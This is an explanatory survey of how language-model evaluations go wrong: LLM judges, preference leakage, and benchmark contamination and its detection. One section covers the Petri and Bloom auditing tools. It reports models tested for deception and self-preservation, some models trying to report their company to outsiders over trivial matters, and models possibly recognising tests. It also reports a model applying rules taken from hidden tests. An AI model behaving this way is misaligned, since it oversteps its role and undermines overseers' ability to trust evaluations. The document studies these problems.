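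The ratings cost about $500, whereas the experts' questions for GPQA, a test of about the same size, cost over $120,000. But the seven qualities favour technical work. The program would probably drop the request for a note to an upstairs neighbour because, though specific and practical, it needs no specialist knowledge or technical accuracy.

GPT-4-Turbo also grades the responses. It writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the model's response with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale, once with each response shown first. This takes 1,000 judgements per model and costs about $20.

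Li and colleagues resampled the judgements many times to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each model's score. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals don't overlap. They also measured agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. A pair counts as 1 if the test and the votes both separate the two models and rank them in the same order, -1 if both separate them but rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The agreement score is the average over all pairs.

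| Measure, for 20 models | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with human votes | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Rank correlation with human votes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

MT-Bench's rank correlation is nearly as high as that of the other two, but it can't confidently separate the models in three-quarters of the pairs. It would therefore be little help to a researcher choosing between two similar models.

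The choice of prompts greatly affects a test set's agreement score. Li and colleagues used BenchBuilder to select 250 prompts from WildChat, and these scored 88.6%, compared with 36.4% for 250 random prompts from the same logs.

People didn't check the quality ratings directly. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings matched "ground truth" labels 85.6% of the time on 200 prompts, but those labels were the majority votes of three other models. The human evidence for the test is therefore its agreement with Chatbot Arena's ranking. This is good evidence that the test predicts votes on that site, where the prompts also came from, and weaker evidence that it predicts what other users prefer. The 20 models ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4-Turbo, which makes them easier to rank than several versions of one model.

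Detailed prompting could also raise a score without making the model more capable. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7. When they applied the same adjustment to both the test and the human votes, agreement between the two was 98.6%. Agreement also depended on the judge. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge and no adjustment, it was only 66.7%, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together reached 91.5%.

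### Tests in which a model plays the user

Some behaviours, such as deceiving a user or resisting shutdown, may appear only over a long conversation or when a model can use tools. Tests for these behaviours take a long time to build, and can then enter training data or become too easy. For these reasons, Anthropic released two tools that generate such tests automatically.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explores how a target model behaves in unusual situations. The researcher gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to play a partner at a wealth-management firm whose files show that the AI adviser will soon be ordered to recommend risky investments. The auditor writes the setting, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target model uses. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the conversation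 on 36 dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation.

The pilot study used 111 instructions on 14 target models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which gave 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but its ratings of other companies' models were closer to theirs. When the same judge scored a conversation twice, the scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

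Anthropic gives no figure for how closely these judges agree with people. It recommends that researchers review a sample by hand, and presents Petri mainly as a way to find behaviours that deserve closer study. Meridian Labs now maintains the tool, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*.

The simulated users aren't very realistic. They used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real chatbot users and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A target model may therefore recognise the test and behave differently. The scenarios may also measure how readily a model plays a part in a story rather than how it judges harm. Some target models tried to report their company to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy, perhaps because they were acting out a story about a scandal.

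The second tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often a known behaviour occurs, in four stages. A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour, invents scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user and the tools in each one. A judge then scores each conversation for the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

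Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand to test the judge. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had 0.75. With 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus could be from about 0.75 to 0.92. There were about three conversations for each of 12 behaviours, so the check gives little evidence about any one behaviour. The researchers had also refined the judging prompts by studying these two models' mistakes.

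Bloom's whole process was tested on models given hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as becoming steadily more cheerful. Bloom found a clear difference between the altered model and the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. The test shows that Bloom can detect strong, deliberately induced behaviours, but not that a measured rate of, say, 20% would hold for real users.

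The rates also depend on the models that run the test. The cheerful model scored about six points above the ordinary one when other models played the user, but only about one point above it when GPT-5 did. For a test of political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. In a test of self-preference, changing how much the testing model reasoned before acting reordered some of the four Claude models, though Sonnet 4.5 almost always had the lowest rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the full configuration with any result.

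### When the judge is related to the teacher

Preference leakage, a judge's bias towards the students of a related model, can distort a test even when people wrote the prompts. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this bias on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a copy of the Mistral 7B base model on each set of answers. They compared these students in pairs, with both students' teachers as judges.

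Let $W_{i,j}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{i,i}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{j,j}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student $i$, and $A_j$ is the same for student $j$. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 60%, so the score is 20%. If one student were simply better, both judges would prefer it and the score would be near zero.

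Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how closely the teacher and judge models were related, using GPT-4o, Gemini and models related to them. The scores are averages over the two tests.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers, and both answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers, but answered different prompts | 22.3% |
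| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.8% |

A developer who chooses a judge that did not help make the training data can thus still get nearly the full effect if the teacher learned from that judge.

The score was -0.1% when GPT-4o and Llama were the teachers and judges, but this doesn't prove that the two are fair. If both rate the same kinds of answers highly, they would agree about which student is better and the score would be near zero, even if human readers disagreed with both.

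The effect depends on what the student learns from the teacher. It fell to 5.2% when the teacher only labelled preference pairs and the student trained on them with DPO. When the student trained on a mix of the teacher's answers and human-written ones, the score rose with the teacher's share, and no amount of the teacher's answers was clearly safe.

Judges couldn't reliably identify their own student models' responses, so their bias towards those responses didn't depend on recognising them. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. In a later experiment, another model rewrote the responses to remove their characteristic style, and the score for the GPT-Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to explain a good part of the effect.

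People didn't judge the students in these experiments, so the score measures disagreement between judges, not distance from human opinion. In a separate test that used human labels, GPT-4 was 17.8 points more likely to wrongly prefer a response from one of its own students, such as Alpaca, than to wrongly reject one. Correcting its verdicts using a held-out set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

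### When the scorer and the training data share a list

A grading program has no stylistic preferences, but its score can still depend on how developers made the training data. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) found this in a study of Korean dialects. Licences prevent researchers from sharing the real dialect data, so Han tested synthetic data as a replacement. A language model wrote sentences in standard Korean, and a program replaced some words with regional forms from a list.

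The test has 1,000 items from five regions. For each model, Han calculated how much of the benefit of real data the synthetic data recovered:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score with synthetic data}-\text{score before training}}{\text{score with real data}-\text{score before training}}$$

Recovery was 92.3% on a score that counted the regional forms in the model's output, and 119.3% on one that checked whether the forms belonged to the right region. The second figure would imply that synthetic dialect was better than real dialect. When Han instead compared the output with dialect sentences from human speakers, recovery was 72.4%.

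The reason was that every regional form on the scoring list was also on the list used to make the training data. Han measures this overlap as

$$\frac{\lvert V_{\text{test}}\cap V_{\text{training}}\rvert}{\lvert V_{\text{test}}\rvert}$$

where $V_{\text{test}}$ is the set of forms that earn credit and $V_{\text{training}}$ is the set that the training program can produce. Here the overlap was 1, its highest possible value, in all five regions.

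Han then withheld a fifth of the forms from the training program and scored models only on those. Recovery for regional forms fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, although the amount of training data stayed the same. Recovery on comprehension, region identification and similarity to human sentences rose by 2 to 3 points. In another experiment, Han kept one model's outputs fixed and changed only the scoring list. Median recovery rose from -54.8% with no overlap to 84.8% with complete overlap, though the first figure is very imprecise.

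No test sentence appeared in the training data, so a search for copied items would have found nothing wrong. The main comparison is between single training runs, and a third of their source sentences differed, but the drop is far larger than the variation Han saw between repeated runs. Overfitting to IFEval's 25 types of constraint is a similar problem.

### One model in every role

Suppose one model writes the training data for a student model, writes the test and grades the student's answers. Users send equal numbers of requests for friendly notes and formal complaints. People would give the student a win rate of 60% on the notes and 40% on the complaints, or 50% overall.

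The teacher's test contains nine friendly notes for every complaint, much like the training data. Human graders would give the student a win rate of $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 40 = 58$% on this test. When the teacher grades, it also gives higher scores to the warm openings it taught the student, which adds 10 points to the win rate on both kinds of request.

| | Teacher grades | People grade |
|---|---|---|
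| Teacher's test | 68% | 58% |
| Users' requests | 60% | 50% |

A new test author who uses real requests removes the 8 points that come from the unrepresentative mix, and a new judge removes the 10 points that come from the teacher's preferences. The developers need both changes to get the true figure of 50%.

Using a different model to write or grade the test set may leave the same biases in place. A second model that starts from the same seed set may produce the same ratio of nine notes to one complaint. A judge from the teacher's model series may share some of the teacher's preferences, and so may an unrelated judge that favors warm openings.

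Changing the judge does not correct a wrong answer key. Suppose the test asks when quiet hours begin in the user's city. The correct time is eleven, but the teacher model wrote "midnight" in both the training data and the key. The student model answers "midnight" and gets full marks, and a new judge that grades by the key will also give it full marks. To remove the error, the new test author has to look up the city's rules.

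## Test items in the training data and how they are removed

A test from an independent author, graded by an independent judge, still gives a false result if its items are in the student's training data, because the student can recall the answers instead of working them out. Contamination can take several forms:

- an exact copy of a test item;
- a near copy, such as the same word problem with different numbers;
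- a paraphrase or translation;
- an item that the teacher reproduces from its own training data, in any of these forms.

Copies and paraphrases of test items enter the training data when developers collect web pages or reuse public datasets. They can also come from the teacher, the model that generates training examples. Many tests are public, so the teacher's own training data may well contain them. When developers ask such a teacher for a programming exercise, it may write out a test problem, word for word or slightly changed. This leakage is harder to notice because the prompt contains no test item and the developers may never have looked at the test.

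Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a likely case of contamination in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples that text-davinci-003 wrote by the Self-Instruct method. It contained reworded versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval (12.8%). One of them asks for a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. This exercise is so common that text-davinci-003 could have produced it without having HumanEval in its training data, but a model trained on CodeAlpaca is still trained on a test problem.

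### Searching for matches

To decontaminate a dataset, developers compare its examples with the test items and remove the matches. *Tulu 3* (2024) compares three methods for finding matches. Exact matching detects the whole test question, n-gram matching detects shared runs of $n$ tokens, and embedding search finds training examples whose vectors are close to the test question's vector.

The Tulu developers chose 8-grams. For a test question $t$ and a training example $s$, they calculate

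$$\text{overlap}(t,s)=\frac{\text{tokens of } t \text{ that lie in an 8-gram shared with } s}{\text{all tokens of } t}$$

A training example and a benchmark item match if their overlap is above 50%. A dataset counts as contaminated if it matches more than 2% of the items in any benchmark. A dataset could therefore contain three of HumanEval's 164 problems without counting as contaminated.

If a contaminated dataset matched an unseen evaluation set, the developers dropped the whole dataset. If it matched a development set, they dropped it only when this did little harm to the student, and otherwise deleted just the matching examples. They removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset because it matched MATH, and 3.5% of a programming dataset because it matched HumanEval. Repeated rounds of decontamination lowered the student's scores slightly, which may be partly due to removing inflation and partly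 due to losing useful examples.

The search compared only the prompts, because developers often have a model rewrite the answers. It would therefore miss a test question that appears inside an answer.

Other projects use the same methods with different settings. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used all three modes of the Tulu toolkit to check the questions that steered its synthetic data generator: exact matching, 5-gram matching with an overlap threshold of 0.3, and embedding matching with a threshold of 0.85. Exact matching flagged nothing, and the other two modes flagged less than 1% for every benchmark. These low rates are hard to interpret in medicine, because the steering questions there came from the official test portion of MedQA, which was also a benchmark in the final evaluation.

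*Tmax* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, flags a training task if it shares even one 13-gram with a benchmark task. This rule would flag a long task that shares only one sentence with a benchmark task, whereas the Tulu rule would not. The paper's own training data had no matches.

Several developers have tried to reduce false matches caused by stock phrases. *MixtureVitae* (2025) removes exam instructions and other boilerplate from the benchmarks, along with any 13-gram that also appears in a benchmark's own training portion. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a method that ignores a list of common 13-grams and runs a second check with 7-grams. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requires a stronger match for short texts.

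### One question and four training examples

The MATH test includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and Yang and colleagues found a paraphrase of it in MATH's human-written training set. The table also includes an exact copy, a version with another number, and a similar question that needs a different calculation. It uses word counts instead of token counts, and the embedding similarities are invented for illustration.

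| Training example | Exact match | 8-gram overlap | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question | Caught | 100%, caught | 1.00, caught |
| "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" | Missed | 0%, missed | 0.95, caught |
| "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 13?" | Missed | 89%, caught | 0.94, caught |
| "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of neither 5 nor 7?" | Passed | 89%, wrongly flagged | 0.90, wrongly flagged |

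The neighbour shares its first eight words with the nine-word test question, so the overlap is 8/9. The paraphrase shares no run longer than "How many". A rule that looks for shared runs of 13 words would miss even the exact copy, because the question is too short to contain one.

With an embedding threshold of 0.85, all four examples count as matches. Raising it to 0.92 would exclude the neighbour, but no single threshold works for every subject. On MMLU, Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might suit abstract algebra but would miss many paraphrases in sociology. A threshold of 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

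N-gram matching can produce false positives on multiple-choice tests. Two different algebra questions can share the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", which is enough for a 10-gram match.

Whether the question about multiples of 13 is contamination is also debatable. The Tulu developers consider such cases trivially different and see catching them as an advantage of n-grams. Yang and colleagues call this an open question, but suspect that a student trained on such pairs mostly memorises the solution.

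### Paraphrases that string matching misses

Yang and colleagues also tested how much a model can gain from training on paraphrased test questions. They had a strong language model reword the questions, and reworded them again whenever a detector such as n-gram matching still flagged the result. They then trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the reworded questions.

| Test and student | Before | After training on reworded items |
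|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval at the time. Training on a Chinese translation of the test items raised the MMLU score to 80.9%, nearly as high as training on an English paraphrase did. The experiment shows that training on paraphrases can raise scores nearly as much as training on the originals. But the Llama models went through the reworded items 16 times, which is an extreme amount of repetition, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a few paraphrases in a large dataset.

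To compare detectors, Yang and colleagues used 100 pairs made of a test item and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. They scored each detector by

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of reworded items caught, $FP$ the number of random pairs wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number of reworded items missed. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Matching 10-grams caught no reworded items, so it scored 0 on all of them. It was also unreliable with exact copies, scoring 0.816 in US history. If it caught every copy, that score implies it wrongly flagged about 45 of 100 random pairs. One embedding model scored between 0.805 and 0.985 on English paraphrases but under 0.2 on Chinese translations. A multilingual model caught the translations but scored only 0.111 on English paraphrases in US history.

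Yang and colleagues' detector uses an embedding search to find the training examples most similar to each test item, then has a strong model such as GPT-4 check whether any of them is a rewording of that item. It scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on MMLU paraphrases and translations. That test used random pairs as negatives, which are easier to reject than close neighbours, so the detector probably makes more mistakes on real data.

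A check of public datasets found reworded versions of 15.4% of the MATH test in MATHInstruct, a collection for training models in mathematics, and of 7.9% of HumanEval in a programming dataset made with Evol-Instruct. MATH's own training set contained reworded versions of 1.6% of its test.

These results have changed practice less than one might expect. A year later, the Tulu developers tried embeddings but couldn't use them to tell paraphrases from questions of the same kind, so they went back to n-grams. *Tmax* still relied on n-grams in 2026. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes a layered check. It starts with exact matching and 8-grams, then uses embeddings to look for paraphrases with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. Anything above 0.95 is nearly identical, so exact matching should already have found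 it.

### Looking for traces in the model

All these searches need the training data, which many companies don't publish. Outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. One common method uses the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a text. If a model has trained on a question, its loss on an answer to that question should be unusually low. The method depends on the gap

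$$G=\text{average loss on unseen questions}-\text{average loss on seen questions}$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten contamination detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They added half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks to the fine-tuning data, with answers from an advanced reasoning model, and kept the other half unseen. They then trained some of the models further with reinforcement learning on clean data.

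The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last column gives the chance that the loss detector ranks a randomly chosen seen question as more suspicious than an unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning | Average score | Loss detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% | |
| Clean and test items | None | 47.2% | 75.5% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% | |
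| Clean and test items | Clean | 45.6% | 61.3% |

After reinforcement learning, the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than the clean one, down from 8.8, but the detector had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. With more reinforcement learning, detectors of this type performed close to chance. The strongest detector, which requires access to data like the model's training data, fell from 89.1% to 80.1%.

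Wang, Li and colleagues trace this to clipping, a rule in many reinforcement-learning algorithms that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. When they removed it, the loss detector fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. They argue that clipping reduces the influence of unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. The model then becomes more confident in its ordinary correct answers to those questions, and $G$ shrinks. Developers normally use clipping to keep training stable, so it can hide contamination unintentionally.

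Detection was even harder when the researchers added the test items last, by fine-tuning finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. The average score of one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so their confidence differed little between seen and unseen questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with that kind of question, but an outsider cannot tell how much.

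### Planted items that resurface

Contamination from pre-training can also have no visible effect on scores at one stage and then raise them at the next. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, continued the pre-training of four small models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they inserted five copies of the test items from GSM8K and MBPP, a test of short Python programs, into the first 2 billion tokens. They then trained both versions further on clean data, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

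The contaminated models' scores jumped when training reached the planted items, then fell back. A check of the base model alone would have missed the effect of the contamination, because the difference from the clean models was close to zero by the end of pre-training. The difference returned after the later training, to more than 2 points in nearly every comparison and about 4 points for the smallest model.

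After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had a larger advantage only on the tests whose items they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also did better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, whose items the researchers had not planted in the training data. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into general skill.

GSMPlus questions are edited versions of GSM8K questions, so a model could benefit from having seen the originals, which weakens the evidence from GSMPlus. The error bars also omit the variation between training runs, which matters when the differences are only a few points.

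### Base models that write out the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model that reproduces test items absent from its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looks for such reproduction in four public base models across 20 benchmarks. Qin and colleagues call the presence of test items in training data "benchleaking" and distinguish it from benchmaxxing, which uses benchmark-like data without the items themselves.

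For most benchmarks, a model received three to five solved examples and one test question, and was allowed to continue past its answer until it reached an output limit. The program compared any further questions the model wrote with the rest of the test set, ignoring items already in the prompt.

Under the matching rule, a test item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the full question, all the options or other context, and the reference answer together. The matching program ignores capitalization and spacing but doesn't accept paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model has to reproduce the benchmark's own reference program, so a different working program doesn't count.

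Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the misspelling "examble". In one run on OpenBookQA, a test of school science, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test's questions completely. Across all runs, it reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA.

To measure how much a score depends on such items, Qin and colleagues recompute it with every leaked item marked wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score:

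$$\text{Anti-Hack}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i(1-l_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test items, $c_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly, and $l_i$ is 1 if the item leaked.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score, 20 benchmarks | Anti-Hack average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
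| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. This is good evidence that its lead is unreliable, but not that it is the weakest of the four, because the score treats every leaked question as one it would have got wrong without the leak. According to the published figures, ERNIE correctly answered about 76% of the leaked GPQA questions and about 50% of the others. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test, so without the leak ERNIE would probably have been level with them. On GSM8K, ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the questions it didn't reproduce, and the best of the other models scored 85% overall.

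The Anti-Hack average probably overstates the leakage for the two least affected models. About a third of their small losses comes from WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ by one word. A model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having trained on it. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of this test. Qin and colleagues warn that these matches aren't evidence of leakage, but they still count against the models in the average.

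The strict rule, which counts a match only when a model reproduces both the question and the reference answer, also misses leaks. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's questions with additional tests, but its reference programs can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the reference program, so its score on that benchmark fell only from 84.8 to 78.7. If a match requires only the question, ERNIE's overall average falls to 60.9, and it still ranks last.

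Self-Instruct generates data through similar continuations. Unlike ordinary seed tasks, Qin and colleagues' prompts contained examples in the benchmark's format and an actual test question. But if developers used a model like ERNIE as a teacher and included school mathematics problems among the seeds, some of the "new" problems it generated could well come from GSM8K.

### Rules from hidden tests

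Tests for agents can leak in another way. An agent receives a written task, and a program then checks its work with tests that the agent can't read. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work Qin and colleagues replicated, reported that Kimi K3.1's output included rules found only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This happened in 23% of K3.1's attempts and in none by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the original rule.

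The replication used one attempt per task, with a language model as judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated a possible hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers asked each model to list its instructions and supplied the beginning of its reasoning, the counts were 34 of 66 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for Kimi K3.

One task is to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices. Music textbooks give typical ranges, so the model could have guessed these. It is harder to explain why a model would still use an old rule after the task has changed, unless it was exposed to the tests. Even that doesn't show how the exposure happened, for example whether an agent that prepared training data had collected the test items.

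### When a model reproduces nothing

Qin and colleagues found no leaked items from several benchmarks, but caution that this doesn't prove the training data were clean. A model trained on paraphrases or translations of test items may never produce the original wording, even though Yang and colleagues' models gained almost as much from these as from the originals. A different prompt might also have drawn out leaked items. For MMLU and the reading test DROP, generation stopped after 256 tokens, which left little room for complete items, especially for DROP, where a match requires the whole passage.

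Kocyigit and Yildirim planted test items in the training data. The items' effect on scores had almost disappeared by the end of pre-training but came back after fine-tuning on clean data. So even if a base model reproduces no test items, its fine-tuned versions could still have an unfair advantage.

Developers who use a model as a teacher therefore still need to search the data it generates for test items, even if such a probe finds nothing. The search needs a method that can find paraphrases, and it can only cover tests that the developers have.

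## Synthetic data that imitates a benchmark without copying it

Benchmark-like data closely resemble a benchmark without containing copied or reworded versions of its items. Developers often call training on such data benchmaxxing. GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, is easy to imitate. A typical item is a short story about someone's eggs, wages or house repairs that takes a few steps of arithmetic to solve, and its reference solution ends with four hash marks and a number. A teacher model could write a hundred thousand new problems in this form, and decontamination tools would find little or nothing to remove.

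*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* lists two other ways to target a benchmark without seeing its test items: tuning a model to the answer format and guessing what the grader rewards.

### Where practice ends and imitation begins

A developer who wants a model to get better at arithmetic might have a teacher model write school math problems of many lengths and styles, some with tables, fractions or irrelevant details. This ordinary practice will probably raise the model's GSM8K score, but a benchmark score is supposed to rise when the skill it measures improves.

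If every problem follows GSM8K's exact template, the student model still practises arithmetic, but it may also learn that nearly every number in the story belongs in the calculation and that the answer is a whole number. Those habits help on GSM8K but can cause errors on real questions, such as one about a phone bill.

The case is harder when a developer runs the model on the benchmark, looks at what it gets wrong, and has a teacher model write new tasks of that kind. If the failures were on test items, those items have influenced the training data, so the test set is no longer unseen, even though no search will find a match. OptimSyn's medical data had this problem, because questions from the test portion of MedQA steered the generator. If the failures were on the benchmark's training portion, the test items did not influence the new data, but that data will still share the benchmark's form.

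Whether synthetic data imitates a benchmark can depend on the sample problems used to generate it, as well as on the method. *Autodata* (2026) describes a system in which several agents write candidate questions in parallel, with sample problems in their instructions so that the questions match the expected difficulty and format. A program then tries the questions on solver models. This procedure would produce benchmark-like data if the samples came from a benchmark, but practice material if they were problems that users bring.

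Imitating a benchmark differs from copying it in degree, and the difference is easier to measure by testing the trained model than by examining the data. If the model's improvement on the benchmark carries over to new problems that need the same skill, the model has learned the skill.

### Measuring the inflation

Measuring that carry-over requires a second test of the same skill and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k as a second test for GSM8K. They showed people examples from GSM8K and had them write 1,205 new problems of similar difficulty. To check the match, they gave annotators four GSM8K problems and one new one, and asked which was new. The annotators were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. With 1,205 attempts, that difference could easily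 be due to chance. But problems that look alike to people may still differ in difficulty for a model.

According to *SHELF* (2026), some models' accuracy fell by up to eight points on the new problems. Even the most overfit models could solve new problems, but less often than their GSM8K scores implied. Zhang and colleagues thought contamination was probably not the full explanation, so training on data that resembles the benchmark may also have contributed.

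Most benchmarks have no such twin. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) developed a systematic method for building one after a benchmark has been released, and they note that making it similar enough to the original is difficult.

Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, used a matched held-out set to compare benchmark-like data with direct training on the test. Their Inflation Score measures how much the added data widen the gap between benchmark and held-out accuracy, relative to a model trained without them. In symbols, this amounts to

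$$\text{Inflation Score}=(B_{\text{added}}-H_{\text{added}})-(B_0-H_0)$$

where $B$ is accuracy on the benchmark, $H$ is accuracy on the held-out set, and the subscript 0 marks the model without the added data. The numbers in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Added data | Benchmark | Held-out set | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 38% | 2 | |
| Test items | 60% | 41% | 19 | 17 |
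| New problems in the benchmark's template | 62% | 45% | 17 | 15 |
| Varied practice problems | 50% | 47% | 3 | 1 |

The 2-point baseline gap might mean only that the held-out problems are slightly harder. Subtracting it keeps that difference from counting as inflation.

A student with a high score may still have learned something. In the example, the template data raise held-out accuracy by 7 points and benchmark accuracy by 22, so the benchmark alone overstates the improvement. The varied problems raise benchmark accuracy by less than half as much as the template data, but they raise held-out accuracy slightly more.

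In controlled experiments at several model sizes, Thankaraj and colleagues found that benchmark-like synthetic data can inflate a score as much as training on the test set itself. The typical effect in a large, mixed training set may be much smaller, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a clean decontamination report as proof that a score is sound.

### The same sum in a different story

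Thankaraj and colleagues also made Factory-GSM to find out what the inflated models had learned. It is a rewrite of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution and changes the surface context.

*GSM-∞*, which introduces a generator of much longer problems, offers a useful way to think about solution structure. It treats a GSM8K problem as a graph in which each quantity is a node and the links show how one quantity is calculated from others. One GSM8K problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses three for breakfast and four for baking, then sells the rest at $2 each. The solution is

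$$(16-3-4)\times 2=18$$

A rewrite of the same kind could describe a print shop that makes 16 posters, spoils three, gives four to its staff and sells the rest at $2 each. The graph is identical, so a model that has learned the arithmetic should do about as well on the second problem as on the first.

The benchmaxxed models did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests they relied on shortcuts tied to the benchmark's familiar settings and wording. But unfamiliar contexts may be a little harder for any model, so the informative comparison is with a model trained without benchmark-like data.

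A high score on such a rewrite would prove less than a low one, because a student could learn a few dozen common sequences of operations, apply them in any setting, and still fail when a problem needed a new sequence. *GSM-SEM* (2026) argues that most GSM8K variants change only names, numbers or phrasing, or add distractors, and leave the underlying facts largely intact. Its generator changes the meaning of the problems more, and it draws new variants at random because models can eventually memorise a fixed set of variants too.

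### Comparing gradients instead of meanings

Embedding search, the usual way to find paraphrases, looks for training examples close in meaning to a test item. It may therefore miss a problem about posters that imitates one about eggs. Thankaraj and colleagues had more success with gradient similarity, which compares the effects of training on two examples.

The gradient of an example lists how the loss would change with each of the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If $g_s$ is the gradient of a training example and $g_t$ that of a test item, their similarity is

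$$\frac{g_s\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two examples would push the weights in exactly the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so researchers usually compress gradients before comparing them.

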